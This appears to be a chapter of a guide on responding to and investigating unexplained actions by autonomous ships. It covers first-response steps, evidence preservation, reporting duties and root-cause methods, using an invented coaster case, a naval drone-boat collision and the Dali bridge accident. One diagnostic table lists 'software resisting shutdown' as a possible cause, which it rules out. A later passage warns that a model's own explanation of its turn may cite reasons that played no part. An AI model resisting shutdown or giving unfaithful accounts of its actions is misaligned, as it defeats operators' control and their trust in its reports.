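By 02:15 on the night of the coaster's unexplained turn, the remote operator has centred the rudder. Nobody knows what moved it, and it could move again at any moment. What the crew and the centre do in the next half hour affects the ship's safety and the chances of finding the cause.

### The first half hour

IMO expects companies to have contingency plans that cover emergencies involving both the ship and a place ashore. Everyone responding should have access to the emergency data, wherever they are, and the response can include suspending operations. The MASS Code doesn't put the steps in order, but this sequence suits most unexplained actions:

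1. Protect people and nearby traffic. Tell everyone on board to keep away from machinery that could start, and warn nearby ships by radio. If the ship can't manoeuvre as the collision regulations require, show the signal for a vessel not under command (at night, two red lights, one above the other).
2. Establish one control location. The bridge and the centre say aloud which of them has control, and everyone else leaves the controls alone.
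3. Take manual control there, and check with a small order that the rudder and engine respond.
4. If the action continues, intervene closer to the machinery. Block the source of the orders, steer from the local panel or, if necessary, stop and isolate the machine.
5. Stop related vessels or move them out of the way.
6. Save any data that a restart or the passage of time would erase.
7. Have each person write down what they saw and heard before they compare accounts.

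An operator with less than a minute before the ship reaches a shoal should take control before using the radio. One person can't quickly do both and also watch traffic, so a colleague should handle the calls and keep track of other ships. Afterwards, each of them should write down what they saw before they discuss it. This is easy to put off, but people who talk an event over tend to adopt parts of each other's accounts, and later they can't tell which parts they saw themselves.

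Related vessels are ships that the same fault could affect, such as those with the same software version or under the same centre, and ships close enough to run into the first one. Stopping them all at once could leave several obstacles in a traffic lane. It may be safer to stop or divert only the nearby ships and have distant ones propose manoeuvres and wait for approval, with extra operators to answer the proposals.

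### The collision off California in July 2025

A US naval test shows why operators should attend to nearby vessels early. In July 2025, an unmanned boat stalled off the California coast. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second unmanned boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which published videos of the collision on 20 August.

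The Maritime Executive identified the drifting boat as a Saronic Corsair and the boat that struck it as a BlackSea GARC, based on their appearance, and asked both builders for confirmation. It said the video showed the moving boat hitting a wave just before the impact and apparently continuing on course afterwards.

The evidence for different parts of this story varies in strength:

| Evidence | What it supports |
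|---|---|
| Video, which Reuters checked with two sources and against images of the coast and the boat | One boat was drifting when another ran into it at speed |
| The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea | Nothing about the cause, because all three declined to comment |
| The Pentagon | The tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach"; it did not answer questions about the cause |
| L3Harris, a supplier of control software for some of the boats | A named executive defended the safety of its product; the company declined to discuss its contract |
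| One unnamed person with direct knowledge | Software failures and human error caused both this accident and the one in Channel Islands Harbor |
| Two unnamed people | After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million |

Reuters does not attribute the detail about fixing a software problem to a specific source, but says a dozen people familiar with the programme contributed to its account. No official has publicly confirmed that detail. The paused contract doesn't show that L3Harris's software was at fault, since a customer might pause work while it investigates. It also isn't public who was supervising the second boat, whether anyone tried to stop it, or whether it had detected the first.

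Keeping the other boats away until the stalled one was moving or under tow would probably have prevented the collision, whatever the software problem was. A boat doing 30 knots covers more than 900 metres a minute, so anyone absorbed in a diagnostic screen is unlikely to notice it in time. The person diagnosing a stopped vessel shouldn't also be responsible for keeping others away from it.

### Restarting the system or keeping the evidence

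Restarting a computer often clears a fault, but it also erases the computer's working memory. On the coaster, that memory may hold the latest list of detected objects, queued orders and open network connections, which could show whether an intruder was involved. A restart can also install a pending update, so the faulty version is no longer running.

Some evidence disappears even if nobody touches anything. If the steering controller keeps its last 5,000 log entries and writes ten a second, it overwrites the record of the turn after about eight minutes. Someone should copy the short logs first, then the working memory, and then the larger records on disk. They should also save the voyage data recorder's data early, because its capsules may keep only the last 48 hours.

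Suppose the coaster's propulsion controller has frozen, and that copying its memory takes three minutes and restarting it takes four. If the ship is drifting at half a knot towards a shoal half a mile away, the crew has an hour and should copy the memory first. In the earlier example of a 200-metre channel, a ship drifting at the same speed reaches the edge in about six and a half minutes. Copying and restarting would take seven minutes, so the crew should restart at once. The safety of people and the ship takes priority over preserving the memory, and no investigator could reasonably object. Even then, someone can usually photograph the screen in the time it takes to reach the switch.

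A company can avoid much of the conflict between regaining control of the ship and preserving the faulty computer's memory by carrying a spare computer. The crew can disconnect the faulty one from the controls, leave it powered so that its memory isn't lost, and run the ship from the spare. But a spare with the same software may have the same fault, so steering by hand is often better. Copying the memory also requires equipment fitted in advance, because a frozen computer may not respond to ordinary commands.

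An engineer from the manufacturer who logs in remotely and reinstalls the software may fix the fault but destroy the evidence needed to explain it. The company operating the ship should block remote changes and automatic updates until it has copied that evidence. This may also be a legal requirement in the UK, where people must preserve all records and equipment that may be relevant to a marine casualty or incident.

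### Who has to know, and how soon

Singapore's port authority advises the crew and company to first stop the situation getting worse, then alert the authority, and only later complete the detailed form, according to IIMS's summary, *MPA Singapore has issued advice on how to conduct effective marine incident reporting*.

IMO's Casualty Investigation Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, mainly binds governments. They must investigate very serious casualties, meaning those that involve the total loss of a ship, a death or severe environmental damage. They must also inform other states with a substantial interest. National law sets the reporting duties of masters and companies, so deadlines differ between countries.

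The UK's current reporting rules, the *Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026*, came into force on 15 May 2026. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Marine Casualty and Marine Incident Reporting* (2026), the master must notify MAIB of any marine casualty or marine incident, and so must the owner unless satisfied that the master has done so. Casualties include deaths, serious injuries, collisions, strandings and major damage. A marine incident is a lesser event that endangered the ship, people or the environment, or would have done so if not corrected.

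The notification must be sent as soon as practicable, by the quickest means, and may not be delayed for the company's own investigation. Failing to report without reasonable cause is an offence. The master of a foreign ship has this duty only when the ship is within a harbour authority's jurisdiction or carrying passengers to or from a UK port, but the agency's own officials must notify MAIB of occurrences anywhere in UK waters.

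Deliberate acts intended to cause harm don't count as marine casualties or incidents, so if a hostile intruder makes an autonomous ship turn, the event might fall outside the duty to report. Nobody on the coaster can know at 02:15 whether an intruder caused the turn, so the company should report the event as it appears and also inform the cyber authority.

Singapore sets reporting deadlines for its own ships worldwide and for all ships in its waters. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Reporting of Marine Casualties and Marine Incidents* (2024) requires the owner, manager, master or person in charge to alert both the authority and Singapore's accident investigators within two hours. A detailed report is due to the authority within 24 hours and to the investigators within seven days. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the two hours run from the event or from the report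 to the company, so counting from the event is safer. The forms have no field for the control location or software version, but the detailed form has a box for other significant information.

As of 2025, US rules require those in charge of a ship to notify the Coast Guard of a marine casualty immediately after dealing with the resulting safety concerns, and to send a written report within five days. Marine casualties include any loss of propulsion, steering or a control system that reduces manoeuvrability, even if it causes no damage. A separate rule covers hazardous conditions on ships in US ports or heading for them.

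In the EU, Directive 2009/18/EC requires member states to ensure that their investigators learn of casualties and incidents without delay. Directive 2002/59/EC requires masters to immediately report to the coastal station any events that affect safety, including failures likely to affect manoeuvrability and defects in steering gear or navigation equipment. National laws set the details of both.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but this duty doesn't appear to cover ships' navigation systems. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under certain EU product laws. These include the law on marine equipment, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under that law (listed in section B of Annex I), and incident reporting isn't one of them. A system can also be high-risk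 if its use is on a separate list, which covers critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply but not ship navigation. This reading is based on the Act as adopted in 2024, and later amendments could change it.

Cyber incidents have their own reporting deadlines. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers larger shipping companies, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive excludes individual ships, but a compromised remote operations centre could well be covered. In the US, evidence of a cyber incident that endangers a ship or port must be reported to the authorities immediately.

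Classification societies and manufacturers usually learn of problems through class rules and contracts, so the company should agree on deadlines with them. The table is a possible plan for the coaster:

| Recipient | Who tells them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Remote operator or officer on the bridge | At once |
| Nearby ships, and the coastal station or port | Master, or an operator on the master's behalf | At once if the ship could endanger others |
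| Company | Master | As soon as the ship is under control |
| Flag state | Company | Within two hours, or sooner if national law requires |
| Accident investigators | Master, with the company checking | As soon as practicable; within two hours under Singapore's rules |
| Cyber authority | Company | At once if it suspects an intrusion |
| Classification society | Company | The same day, if the event casts doubt on certified equipment |
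| Manufacturer | Company | The same day, with a request to change nothing |

On a crewless ship, the master is ashore and may change during an event. The centre should decide beforehand which master reports the event. The one in charge when the action began is a sensible choice, because that person saw the action.

### An unexplained action that nobody has to report

The coaster's turn could easily fall outside all of these rules. If another ship had been half a mile away and had to swerve, the turn would count as a marine incident in the UK, where the Maritime and Coastguard Agency gives close-quarters situations needing urgent action as an example. But if the nearest ship was three miles away, the coaster would only have circled in empty water without the operator's correction. A company could honestly conclude that the turn endangered no one.

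The UK doesn't require equipment defects to be reported unless they relate to a casualty or incident. The American wording doesn't clearly cover this case, because the rudder followed every order it received and the ship hadn't lost its steering. The European duty might apply if the navigation equipment was defective, but nobody knows yet whether it was.

The MASS Code doesn't close this gap. Companies have to give logged data to the administration on request, but an administration that has never heard of the turn has no reason to request it. The company may delete the log after 30 days. The clearest duty is in the ISM Code, IMO's mandatory code on safety management, which requires companies to report and analyse hazardous situations internally, but the information need not leave the company.

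Reporting rules use danger and damage as their thresholds, which is reasonable for deciding where to send investigators. But the same software fault can cause a harmless turn in empty water and a dangerous one in a crowded strait. If a fleet has 20 unexplained turns a year and one in 20 happens close enough to danger to be reportable, the authorities hear of about one a year and may treat it as an isolated event.

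A company could close the gap by reporting every unexplained action to its flag state, at least during IMO's experience-building phase. Twenty short reports a year would be manageable. Companies may fear, with some reason, that they will lose their approval if they report frankly, while competitors that report less keep theirs.

### Confidential near-miss schemes

Confidential schemes are meant to remove the fear of reporting. On 17 August 2026, the Singapore Shipping Association and the country's National Maritime Safety at Sea Council opened the Singapore Near Miss Reporting System, an online channel that anyone can use. It covers near misses in Singapore port waters, according to The Straits Times' *Drones used for the first time to fight fire on ship*. The port authority's chief executive, Ang Wee Keong, said at the launch that speaking up about a close call "is not an admission of failure".

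The scheme follows the model of CHIRP, a British charity founded in 1982 that runs confidential reporting for aviation and shipping. According to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *MPA And Industry Partners Launch Initiatives to Enhance Maritime Safety* (2026), CHIRP receives the reports and passes anonymised information to the council, which draws lessons for the industry. Singapore had invited confidential reports since at least 2015, but these went to the port authority. People may be more willing to report to a charity than to their regulator.

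Whether the coaster's turn counts as a near miss depends on the definition. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Near-Miss Reporting* (2015) defines a near miss as a sequence of events that could have caused a loss, which "only by a fortuitous break in the chain" did not happen. The turn may not fit this definition, because an operator who notices and stops it is a safeguard working as intended, and in empty water there may have been no loss to avert. Operators should report such cases anyway and let the people running the reporting scheme classify them.

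Reports about autonomous ships are harder to anonymize because there are so few of these ships. A report that "an autonomous coaster turned without an order near the western anchorage" may identify the ship to everyone in the port. Removing the ship type and software version would protect the reporter, but other companies with the same software would not know that the report concerns them. To solve this, the scheme could contact the manufacturer and its customers directly, with the reporter's consent.

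The port authority also announced an agreement with Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, to test autonomous and remote operations in Singapore port waters. Ocean Infinity will share practical lessons, and the trials would be a good source of near-miss reports. The scheme is less than two months old, so there is no evidence yet of how many people will use it. It doesn't replace any report required by law.

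### A first report on the coaster's turn

A first report should give someone who wasn't involved enough information to act, even if they don't know the cause. The example below uses the main headings of Singapore's initial notice and adds the control location, the software version and a list of unknowns. Its details are invented and continue from the operator's log entry.

*Initial report, sent at 03:05 UTC by the master. The ship's name, IMO number, flag, company and the master's telephone number are on the cover sheet.*

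| Heading | Report |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 02:14 UTC, open water; coordinates on the cover sheet, checked by radar |
| What happened | The ordered rudder changed from 0 to 10 degrees starboard at 02:14:06, and the rudder followed. The heading went from 000 to about 045. The remote operator had not ordered a turn and saw no alert |
| Consequences | No injury, contact or pollution, and no damage found so far. Nearest ship on radar: 3 miles |
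| Control at the time | Desk 2 at the remote operations centre; navigation system performing collision avoidance; software 4.2, model 17 |
| Actions taken | 02:14:55: remote operator took manual control and centred the rudder. 02:24: crew saved the voyage data recorder. 02:28: centre set two other ships with software 4.2 to wait for approval before turning. 02:35: bridge took control |
| Evidence | Navigation computer disconnected from the steering, still powered, not restarted. Copying its memory now |
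| Not known | Who or what sent the order at 02:14:06; whether an alert appeared elsewhere; whether other desks sent orders; whether the ship's clock was correct |
| Present state | Officer steering by hand at 8 knots; ship responding normally |
| Next report | By 14:00 UTC, or at once if the action happens again |

Writing "The navigation system turned the ship" in the report would be a guess, and so would writing "operator error", "software glitch" or "cyber attack". "Uncommanded turn" is wrong, though it sounds neutral, because the rudder did receive a command. Words such as "panicked" or "refused" are worse, since they attribute a state of mind to software before anyone has read its log.

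The master should leave "no damage" out of the first report, because the crew can't confirm it in the dark, and should send the report while some facts are still unknown. If the command log shows an hour later that a colleague at another desk sent the order, the master should put that in the next report and leave the first unchanged.

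## Finding the cause and deciding whether to sail again

The master's first report on the coaster's turn leaves one question open above all: who or what sent the order at 02:14:06? Until someone answers it, the company can only guess whether the navigation system is fit to steer again. A good diagnosis ends with one explanation that fits every record and that engineers can reproduce at will. These steps usually lead there:

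1. Fix the timeline. Put the entries from every log in one list, with the times as logged.
2. Correct the clocks, using events that appear in two logs.
3. Trace the thrust or rudder movement back to the last valid command, and then to its sender.
4. List the rival causes, including the dull ones.
5. Write down what each cause should have left in the logs.
6. Eliminate the causes that the records contradict.
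7. Reproduce the event on a test bench or in a simulator.
8. Ask why the safeguards allowed it.

Written predictions are worth making before reading the logs. An investigator who already suspects an intruder can find something odd in almost any log, and a prediction made beforehand is harder to reinterpret to fit that suspicion.

### An invented case: a thruster starts alongside

This case is invented. The navigation system has just brought the coaster alongside a quay on its port side while a remote operator at desk 2 supervised. At 14:02:10, the officer on the bridge presses the button that disengages autonomy. At 14:06:41, the bow thruster starts and pushes the bow against the quay for 24 seconds, until the engineer hits the local stop. Nobody is hurt.

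The investigators collect four logs. The gateway is the computer on board that receives orders from shore.

| Log | Logged time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Centre's command log | 14:01:45 | Link to the ship lost |
| | 14:01:54 | Desk 2 orders bow thruster 30% to port (message 5127); no confirmation |
| | 14:06:39 | Link restored |
| Ship's gateway | 13:57:05 | Link lost |
| | 13:57:30 | Autonomy off |
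| | 14:01:59 | Link restored |
| | 14:02:00 | Message 5127 received for the first time; age 6 seconds; passed to thruster |
| Navigation computer | 14:01:50 | Orders bow thruster to 0% |
| | 14:02:10 | Autonomy off, by bridge button |
| | 14:03 to 14:10 | Status normal every minute; no orders |
| Thruster controller | 14:01:50 | Order of 0% from navigation computer; motor stops |
| | 14:06:40 | Order of 30% to port from gateway |
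| | 14:06:41 | Motor starts |
| | 14:07:05 | Local stop pressed |

The thruster controller received an order from the gateway at 14:06:40, but the gateway has no entry for that time. A hurried investigator might miss this and take the logged times at face value. Desk 2's order then looks like a routine part of the docking, because it reached the ship ten seconds before the officer disengaged autonomy. The thruster seems to start more than four minutes later for no reason, and the investigator might order a new motor starter.

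The gateway and the navigation computer both recorded autonomy switching off, but their times differ by 4 minutes 40 seconds. The gateway's times for the loss and return of the link differ from the centre's by the same amount. The gateway's clock was therefore slow by a constant amount, and a check against satellite time confirms that the error was in the gateway's clock. The investigators didn't calculate the correction by matching the two entries for the thruster order, because that would have assumed the answer.

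With the clock corrected, message 5127 reached the ship at 14:06:40, one second before the motor started. The investigators can now compare the logs with what each rival cause predicts. (The section on why a ship can move after shutdown explains how each of them arises.)

| Possible cause | What it should leave in the logs | This case |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, current or leftover speed | Movement without motor power | Ruled out: the motor started |
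| Fault in the thruster or its starter | The motor starts with no order before it | Ruled out: an order came one second earlier |
| Person at another station | A fresh order with that station's name | Ruled out: the only order was almost five minutes old |
| Standby controller | The main controller's signal stops, and the standby sends an order within seconds | Ruled out: the order came from the gateway |
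| Controller restarting | A gap, start-up entries, then the last stored order | Ruled out: no gap |
| Fallback response | Entry into a fallback state, then its predefined order | Ruled out: no such entry |
| False position signals | Thrusters correct a drift that radar doesn't show | Ruled out: nothing was holding position |
| Software resisting shutdown | After the shutdown order arrives, the software sends an order or changes a setting to stay active | Ruled out: it sent nothing after 14:02:10 |
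| Centre resending a stored value | A new message number and time after the link returns | Ruled out: old number, old time |
| Forged or repeated order | A number missing from the sender's log, or one the ship has already used | No sign: the number matches and is new to the ship |
| Old order arriving late | An old number and time, first received just after the link returns | Fits |

The absence of a relevant entry in the navigation computer's log counts as evidence because the status entries show that the log was working. Faulty software can also write a faulty log, so it helps that the thruster controller separately recorded the gateway as the source.

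An intruder who intercepted the genuine message and released it later would have left the same log entries as an old order arriving late, so the investigators copy the memory of the shore equipment that handles the ship's satellite link. That equipment had stored message 5127 when the link dropped and sent it when the link returned. Nobody had logged in from outside in between, so a late order is the remaining explanation.

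On a test bench, engineers connect the same gateway and thruster controller to a simulated motor and repeat the sequence. With the clock 4 minutes 40 seconds slow, the motor starts in all ten runs. With the clock right, the gateway rejects the order every time. Still with the clock right, they then send the order five seconds before autonomy goes off and restore the link two seconds after, so the order is seven seconds old when it arrives. The motor starts again, because the gateway accepts any order less than ten seconds old. Correcting the clock alone would therefore have only partly fixed the fault.

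The ten-second rule was one of three safeguards that should have stopped the thruster. Technicians had disconnected the gateway's time source during a refit nine months earlier, and its internal clock had since lost about a second a day. The gateway therefore calculated the order's age as six seconds when it was actually 4 minutes 46 seconds. For most of those nine months, new orders had been arriving with timestamps ahead of the gateway's clock, and the gateway accepted them because its rule checked only for old orders. An alert for such timestamps would have revealed the clock error within weeks.

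The ship also had a fallback that should have cut power to the thrusters after 30 seconds without a link while alongside, in this case at 14:02:15. But the fallback was part of the navigation system, which the officer had switched off five seconds earlier. The company also had a rule that only a person on board may start a thruster alongside, but it applied to the navigation system's own decisions, so the gateway never checked orders from shore against it.

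### Fault trees and systems-theoretic analysis

There are two main ways to organise the question of why the safeguards failed, and they suit different faults.

In a fault tree, investigators start from the unwanted event and break it down into combinations of smaller failures. An AND gate means that all the failures below it have to occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For the thruster, the top of the tree is

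unwanted start = old order arrives AND expiry check passes it AND thruster has power

If the first happens in 1 of 100 port calls, the second in 1 of 50 and the third in 1 of 5, and they are independent, the thruster starts in 1 of 25,000 calls. The tree also shows that removing any one of the three prevents this event, and cutting the power is the simplest way to do that.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are independent and on the use of average probabilities. After the time source had been disconnected for months, the expiry check would have passed the old order on every call instead of 1 in 50, which raised the risk to 1 in 500. A bigger weakness is that a fault tree contains only what its authors thought of. Few people would include a branch in which the officer presses the right button, the button works as designed, and this switches off the protection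 against a lost link.

Analysts can look for problems of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas developed. Neurohr and colleagues describe four steps, in which analysts define the losses to avoid, draw who and what controls the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could lead to each. A control action can be unsafe because someone omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or too late. An analyst who applies these steps to "disengage autonomy" has to ask what happens if the officer does it while the link is down and the thruster has power.

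STPA is meant for use before an accident, and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), also by Leveson, applies the same model of control afterwards. Investigators collect the basic facts, draw the control structure, examine each person and device in it, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommend changes. They ask what each person was responsible for, what that person knew, and why their actions made sense at the time. The officer may have believed that "autonomy off" made the thruster safe, because the manual described the button as stopping "automatic thrusters". The refit contractor may not have been told to check the clocks. The company may have tested the button only while the link was working.

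Neither STPA nor CAST gives a probability, and a diagram of who controls what won't help anyone find one bad terminal among thousands. Fault trees are better at that. According to Neurohr and colleagues, fault trees work especially well for hardware-dominated systems, while STPA suits complex interactions and software. They also cite a literature review that found STPA was the only method the reviewed studies had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. That is a reason to try STPA for remote operations, though the finding may reflect how few studies have looked at them. IMO lists STPA among its references for risk assessment under the MASS Code.

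After an unexplained action, it is sensible to find the physical or software fault with a fault tree, then use CAST to find out why the fault mattered. If investigators stopped after the fault tree, they would replace the coaster's clock but leave the button unchanged.

### How investigators found a loose wire on the Dali

The invented logs showed the cause, but the logs from the container ship Dali, a conventional ship with a full crew, did not. The investigators had to wait for the fault to come back.

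The Dali lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge four minutes later. Six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first loss of power that night to a breaker called HR1, which opened without warning at 01:25:00. The breaker fed one of two transformers that supplied the low-voltage system, which ran the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pumps.

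Investigators began testing on 1 April with the owner, the operator, the shipbuilder and others. HR1 failed to close that day. On 10 April it worked several times in front of the builder's breaker specialist, then tripped during a changeover between the transformers. The builder attributed this to a false alarm caused by the repeated testing, and the examination ended without an explanation. But the team left the ship's power running through the same transformer as on the night of the accident, to see what would happen.

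Two days later the low-voltage system blacked out again. On 24 April engineers attached instruments to measure the electrical supply continuously, and found nothing abnormal while the crew switched equipment on and off. On 29 April, at about 06:12, the breaker opened again, and the readings pointed to a fault on the supply side of the transformer. The engineers checked the breaker on the other side, found nothing wrong, and moved on to HR1. A device that holds HR1 closed had lost its control voltage. They checked the device's circuit wire by wire and found one wire loose in its terminal.

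The breaker closed when they pushed the wire back in, and the ship blacked out when they pulled it out, again with no alarm. The ship's monitoring system registered nothing abnormal because a crew member who opens HR1 on purpose also interrupts that control voltage.

In the laboratory, NTSB engineers found that a printed label sleeve covered the collar at the end of the wire, making the end too thick to fit fully into the terminal. The tip had been resting against a closed spring clamp, and this contact carried current until something moved the wire. Burn marks from electrical arcing supported this finding. NTSB could not establish whether the wire had slipped out before that night or at the moment of the blackout.

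The breaker worked properly on 10 April, which shows why a few successful tests are weak grounds for clearing a ship to sail. With the suspect transformer in use, the power failed after about two days and then after about five. If failures came at random with an average gap of three and a half days, the unrepaired ship would have passed a one-day test about three times in four.

The Dali had also blacked out twice in port the day before, and it blacked out again at 01:27:04, two minutes after the first blackout that night. The four blackouts had three different triggers, so a search for a single cause would have failed. A crew member had closed an exhaust damper by mistake, a wire had come loose, and twice the generators ran short of fuel because a pump did not restart by itself after a power loss. The NTSB also ruled out other possible causes, including the fuel, which passed two rounds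 of laboratory tests.

The voyage data recorder was of limited help. It stopped storing navigation data three seconds into the blackout and resumed when the power returned 55 seconds later. The satellite receiver and the gyrocompass had backup power and kept producing data, but nothing stored it. The recorder captured only the bridge's side of telephone calls with the engine room. It also mixed several microphones into one channel, so alarms drowned out voices, and nobody could separate the sounds afterwards. A full download took 36 continuous hours on the manufacturer's equipment. The NTSB had to build its timeline from the recorder, camera footage and the ship's alarm system.

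A better recorder would have shortened that reconstruction, but it probably would not have shortened the search for the wire, because no log distinguished a loss of control voltage from a deliberate switch-off.

The NTSB names the loose wire and the label in its statement of probable cause, but it also investigated why a brief power loss led to the loss of the ship's propulsion. The engine was set to shut down when cooling pressure fell, and the bridge had six seconds to cancel the shutdown while many other alarms were going off. The transformer breakers were on manual, so the crew took 58 seconds to restore power that automatic mode would have restored in about ten. For at least seven months, the crew had been supplying two generators through the pump that could not restart itself. Managers ashore didn't know this, although they were in touch with the ship at least daily.

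The crew had completed a six-monthly switchboard inspection three days before the accident. The inspection instructions did not specify a check of every control wire, and checking thousands of terminals by hand could have loosened other connections. The NTSB thinks an infrared camera might have shown the bad connection as a warm spot.

### When the suspect is a learned model

Investigators can test a neural network by changing its inputs, much as they might test a circuit by disconnecting a wire. Suppose the command log shows that the navigation system ordered the coaster's turn at 02:14. The system's list of objects includes a ship half a mile ahead that the cameras don't show. It was raining at the time, which may have caused a false detection. The system also should have announced the turn, and its failure to do so is a separate fault to trace.

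The investigators first replay the recorded inputs through the same software and model. If the system orders the turn every time, the replay reproduces the cause and they can experiment on it. If it orders the turn only sometimes, the result depends on timing or random numbers, and they need many runs to estimate how often it happens. If it never orders the turn, the recording lacks something that affected the decision, or the fault was in the computer that ran the model.

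They then change one input at a time. The numbers here are invented.

| Input | Runs that order the turn |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 of 20 |
| False echo removed from the radar picture | 0 of 20 |
| An equal patch of empty sea altered instead | 20 of 20 |
| Echo kept, rain removed | 1 of 20 |
| Echo kept, camera pictures blanked out | 20 of 20 |

Altering a patch of empty sea tests whether the model reacts to the editing itself. In this example it doesn't, so the echo and the rain together produce the turn. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the cameras should have cast doubt on the echo but had no influence on the decision.

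Comparing model versions helps to show when the fault appeared. If model 16 ignores the echo and model 17 turns for it, something in the newer model's training probably caused the fault, although there may be no single line of code to correct. The supplier may then offer model 18, which handles this case correctly. The company should run models 17 and 18 on a large set of recorded encounters and examine every difference. If they differ in 40 of 2,000 encounters, and model 18 turns dangerously late for a small boat in three of those, the supplier has fixed one fault but introduced another.

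Investigators can also ask the model why it turned, if it can produce text or has a language model attached. Asking takes little effort, and the answer may suggest something to test. But like any explanation written after the event, the answer may give a reason that played no part in the turn. The wording of the question can also shape the answer. For example, "Why did you avoid the ship?" is likely to produce a reason for avoiding a ship. If the answer is that the echo was too close, the investigators can remove the echo, as they did above, and see whether the turn disappears. An explanation they can't test this way doesn't belong in the findings.

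### How many clean starts are enough?

After a repair, companies usually run the equipment for a while and see whether the fault returns. Suppose a thruster has started by itself once in 200 starts. By the rule of three, it takes about 600 starts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below 1 in 200. At four starts a day, that is 150 days. If the repair had done nothing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failure in the first 200 starts.

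Even 600 starts may be too few, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the original failure rate. One failure in 200 starts is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 36 to 1 in 7,900. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an unrepaired thruster would have a 55% chance of completing 600 starts without a failure.

Checking a repair takes far fewer tests if the fault can be reproduced. In the invented case, the motor started in ten out of ten bench tests under the right conditions, so the true rate under those conditions was very probably above 74%. If a repair did nothing, the chance of ten clean tests in a row would then be less than one in 500,000. Ten tests under those conditions therefore give much stronger evidence than 600 ordinary starts. The company would have learned nothing about this fault from 600 starts with the link up, because the fault occurs only when the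 link drops.

### Returning to service

The decision depends mainly on how much the investigators know and how much harm a repeat could do.

| What investigators know | Before the system returns | Limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They can reproduce the fault, and the repair stops it | Pass the tests that failed before; repair the safeguards; check similar ships | Normal authority after a short trial |
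| They have a likely cause but can't reproduce it | Repair it, and add a barrier that works whatever the cause | The system proposes and waits in similar situations; extra recording |
| They have no cause | Add a barrier against every cause that they couldn't rule out | As above, with a person at the local controls, and only where a repeat would do little harm |

Checking similar ships matters even when it reveals no further faults. After the loose wire was found on the Dali, the ship's operator had an outside engineer inspect the switchboards of the Dali and two other ships, and he found no other loose wires.

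A barrier that works whatever the cause is usually physical. For the coaster's thruster, it is a breaker kept locked while the ship is alongside. For the turn at 02:14, it could be an officer at the wheel with the navigation system disconnected from the steering. If a repeat could kill someone and no such barrier exists, the function should stay off. The ship can still sail if it has enough people to do that work by hand, but four people on a coaster may not be able to keep that up for long.

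A company can't keep an expensive system idle forever because of one event that nobody can explain, so the limits should have an end. The company could lift them after an agreed number of encounters of the relevant kind have passed without a problem. In the meantime, it could install extra sensors and logs to make a second event easier to explain. It should set the number before the trial starts, because after three quiet weeks with a customer waiting, it will be tempted to settle for too few. The tanker Prospero went back to sea after its unexplained accident in Milford Haven and lost control again in the following months. The later accidents had other causes, so a correct diagnosis of the first might not have prevented them.

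### Approval after a repair

Paragraph 8.2.5 of the MASS Code, which covers re-evaluating the concept of operations after a change, also applies to repairs that alter hardware or software. If a change in the original assumptions, systems or equipment alters the concept of operations, paragraph 6.4.2 calls for repeating the affected part of the risk assessment. The administration may decide how much work that takes.

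Resetting the coaster's gateway clock probably doesn't change the concept of operations. Making the disengage button block orders from shore does change it, because the remote operator can then no longer help with the thrusters after the officer presses the button. A temporary limit, such as having the system propose turns and wait for approval, is also an operational change, so the company has to re-evaluate even if the limit makes the system more cautious.

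A new version of a learned model falls between these cases, because it can change every manoeuvre while the concept of operations stays the same. Read narrowly, paragraph 6.4.2 would not apply to it, but other provisions of the Code could. IMO also expects a risk assessment after changes to any major characteristic that may affect the ship's autonomous or remote functions, and additional surveys after major repairs, which may include those that follow serious failures. A company should treat a new model as a major change and ask the administration to agree. Remote operators should take part in the tests, as the Code recommends for validation before certification. Neither 8.2.5 nor 6.4.2 settles whether the ship may sail in the meantime, so the company needs an answer on that too, preferably in writing.

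These provisions go further than the ISM Code, which NTSB criticises for having no requirement to manage the risks of change. IMO began a comprehensive review of the ISM Code in June 2025. But a rule about changes works only if someone recognises the change. The Dali's crew had quietly adopted the pump that could not restart itself as the normal fuel supply for two generators, and no manager ashore was given a change to assess. Before the coaster sails again, someone should compare its actual settings, software versions and working habits with the approved documents, and ask the crew which workarounds they use.
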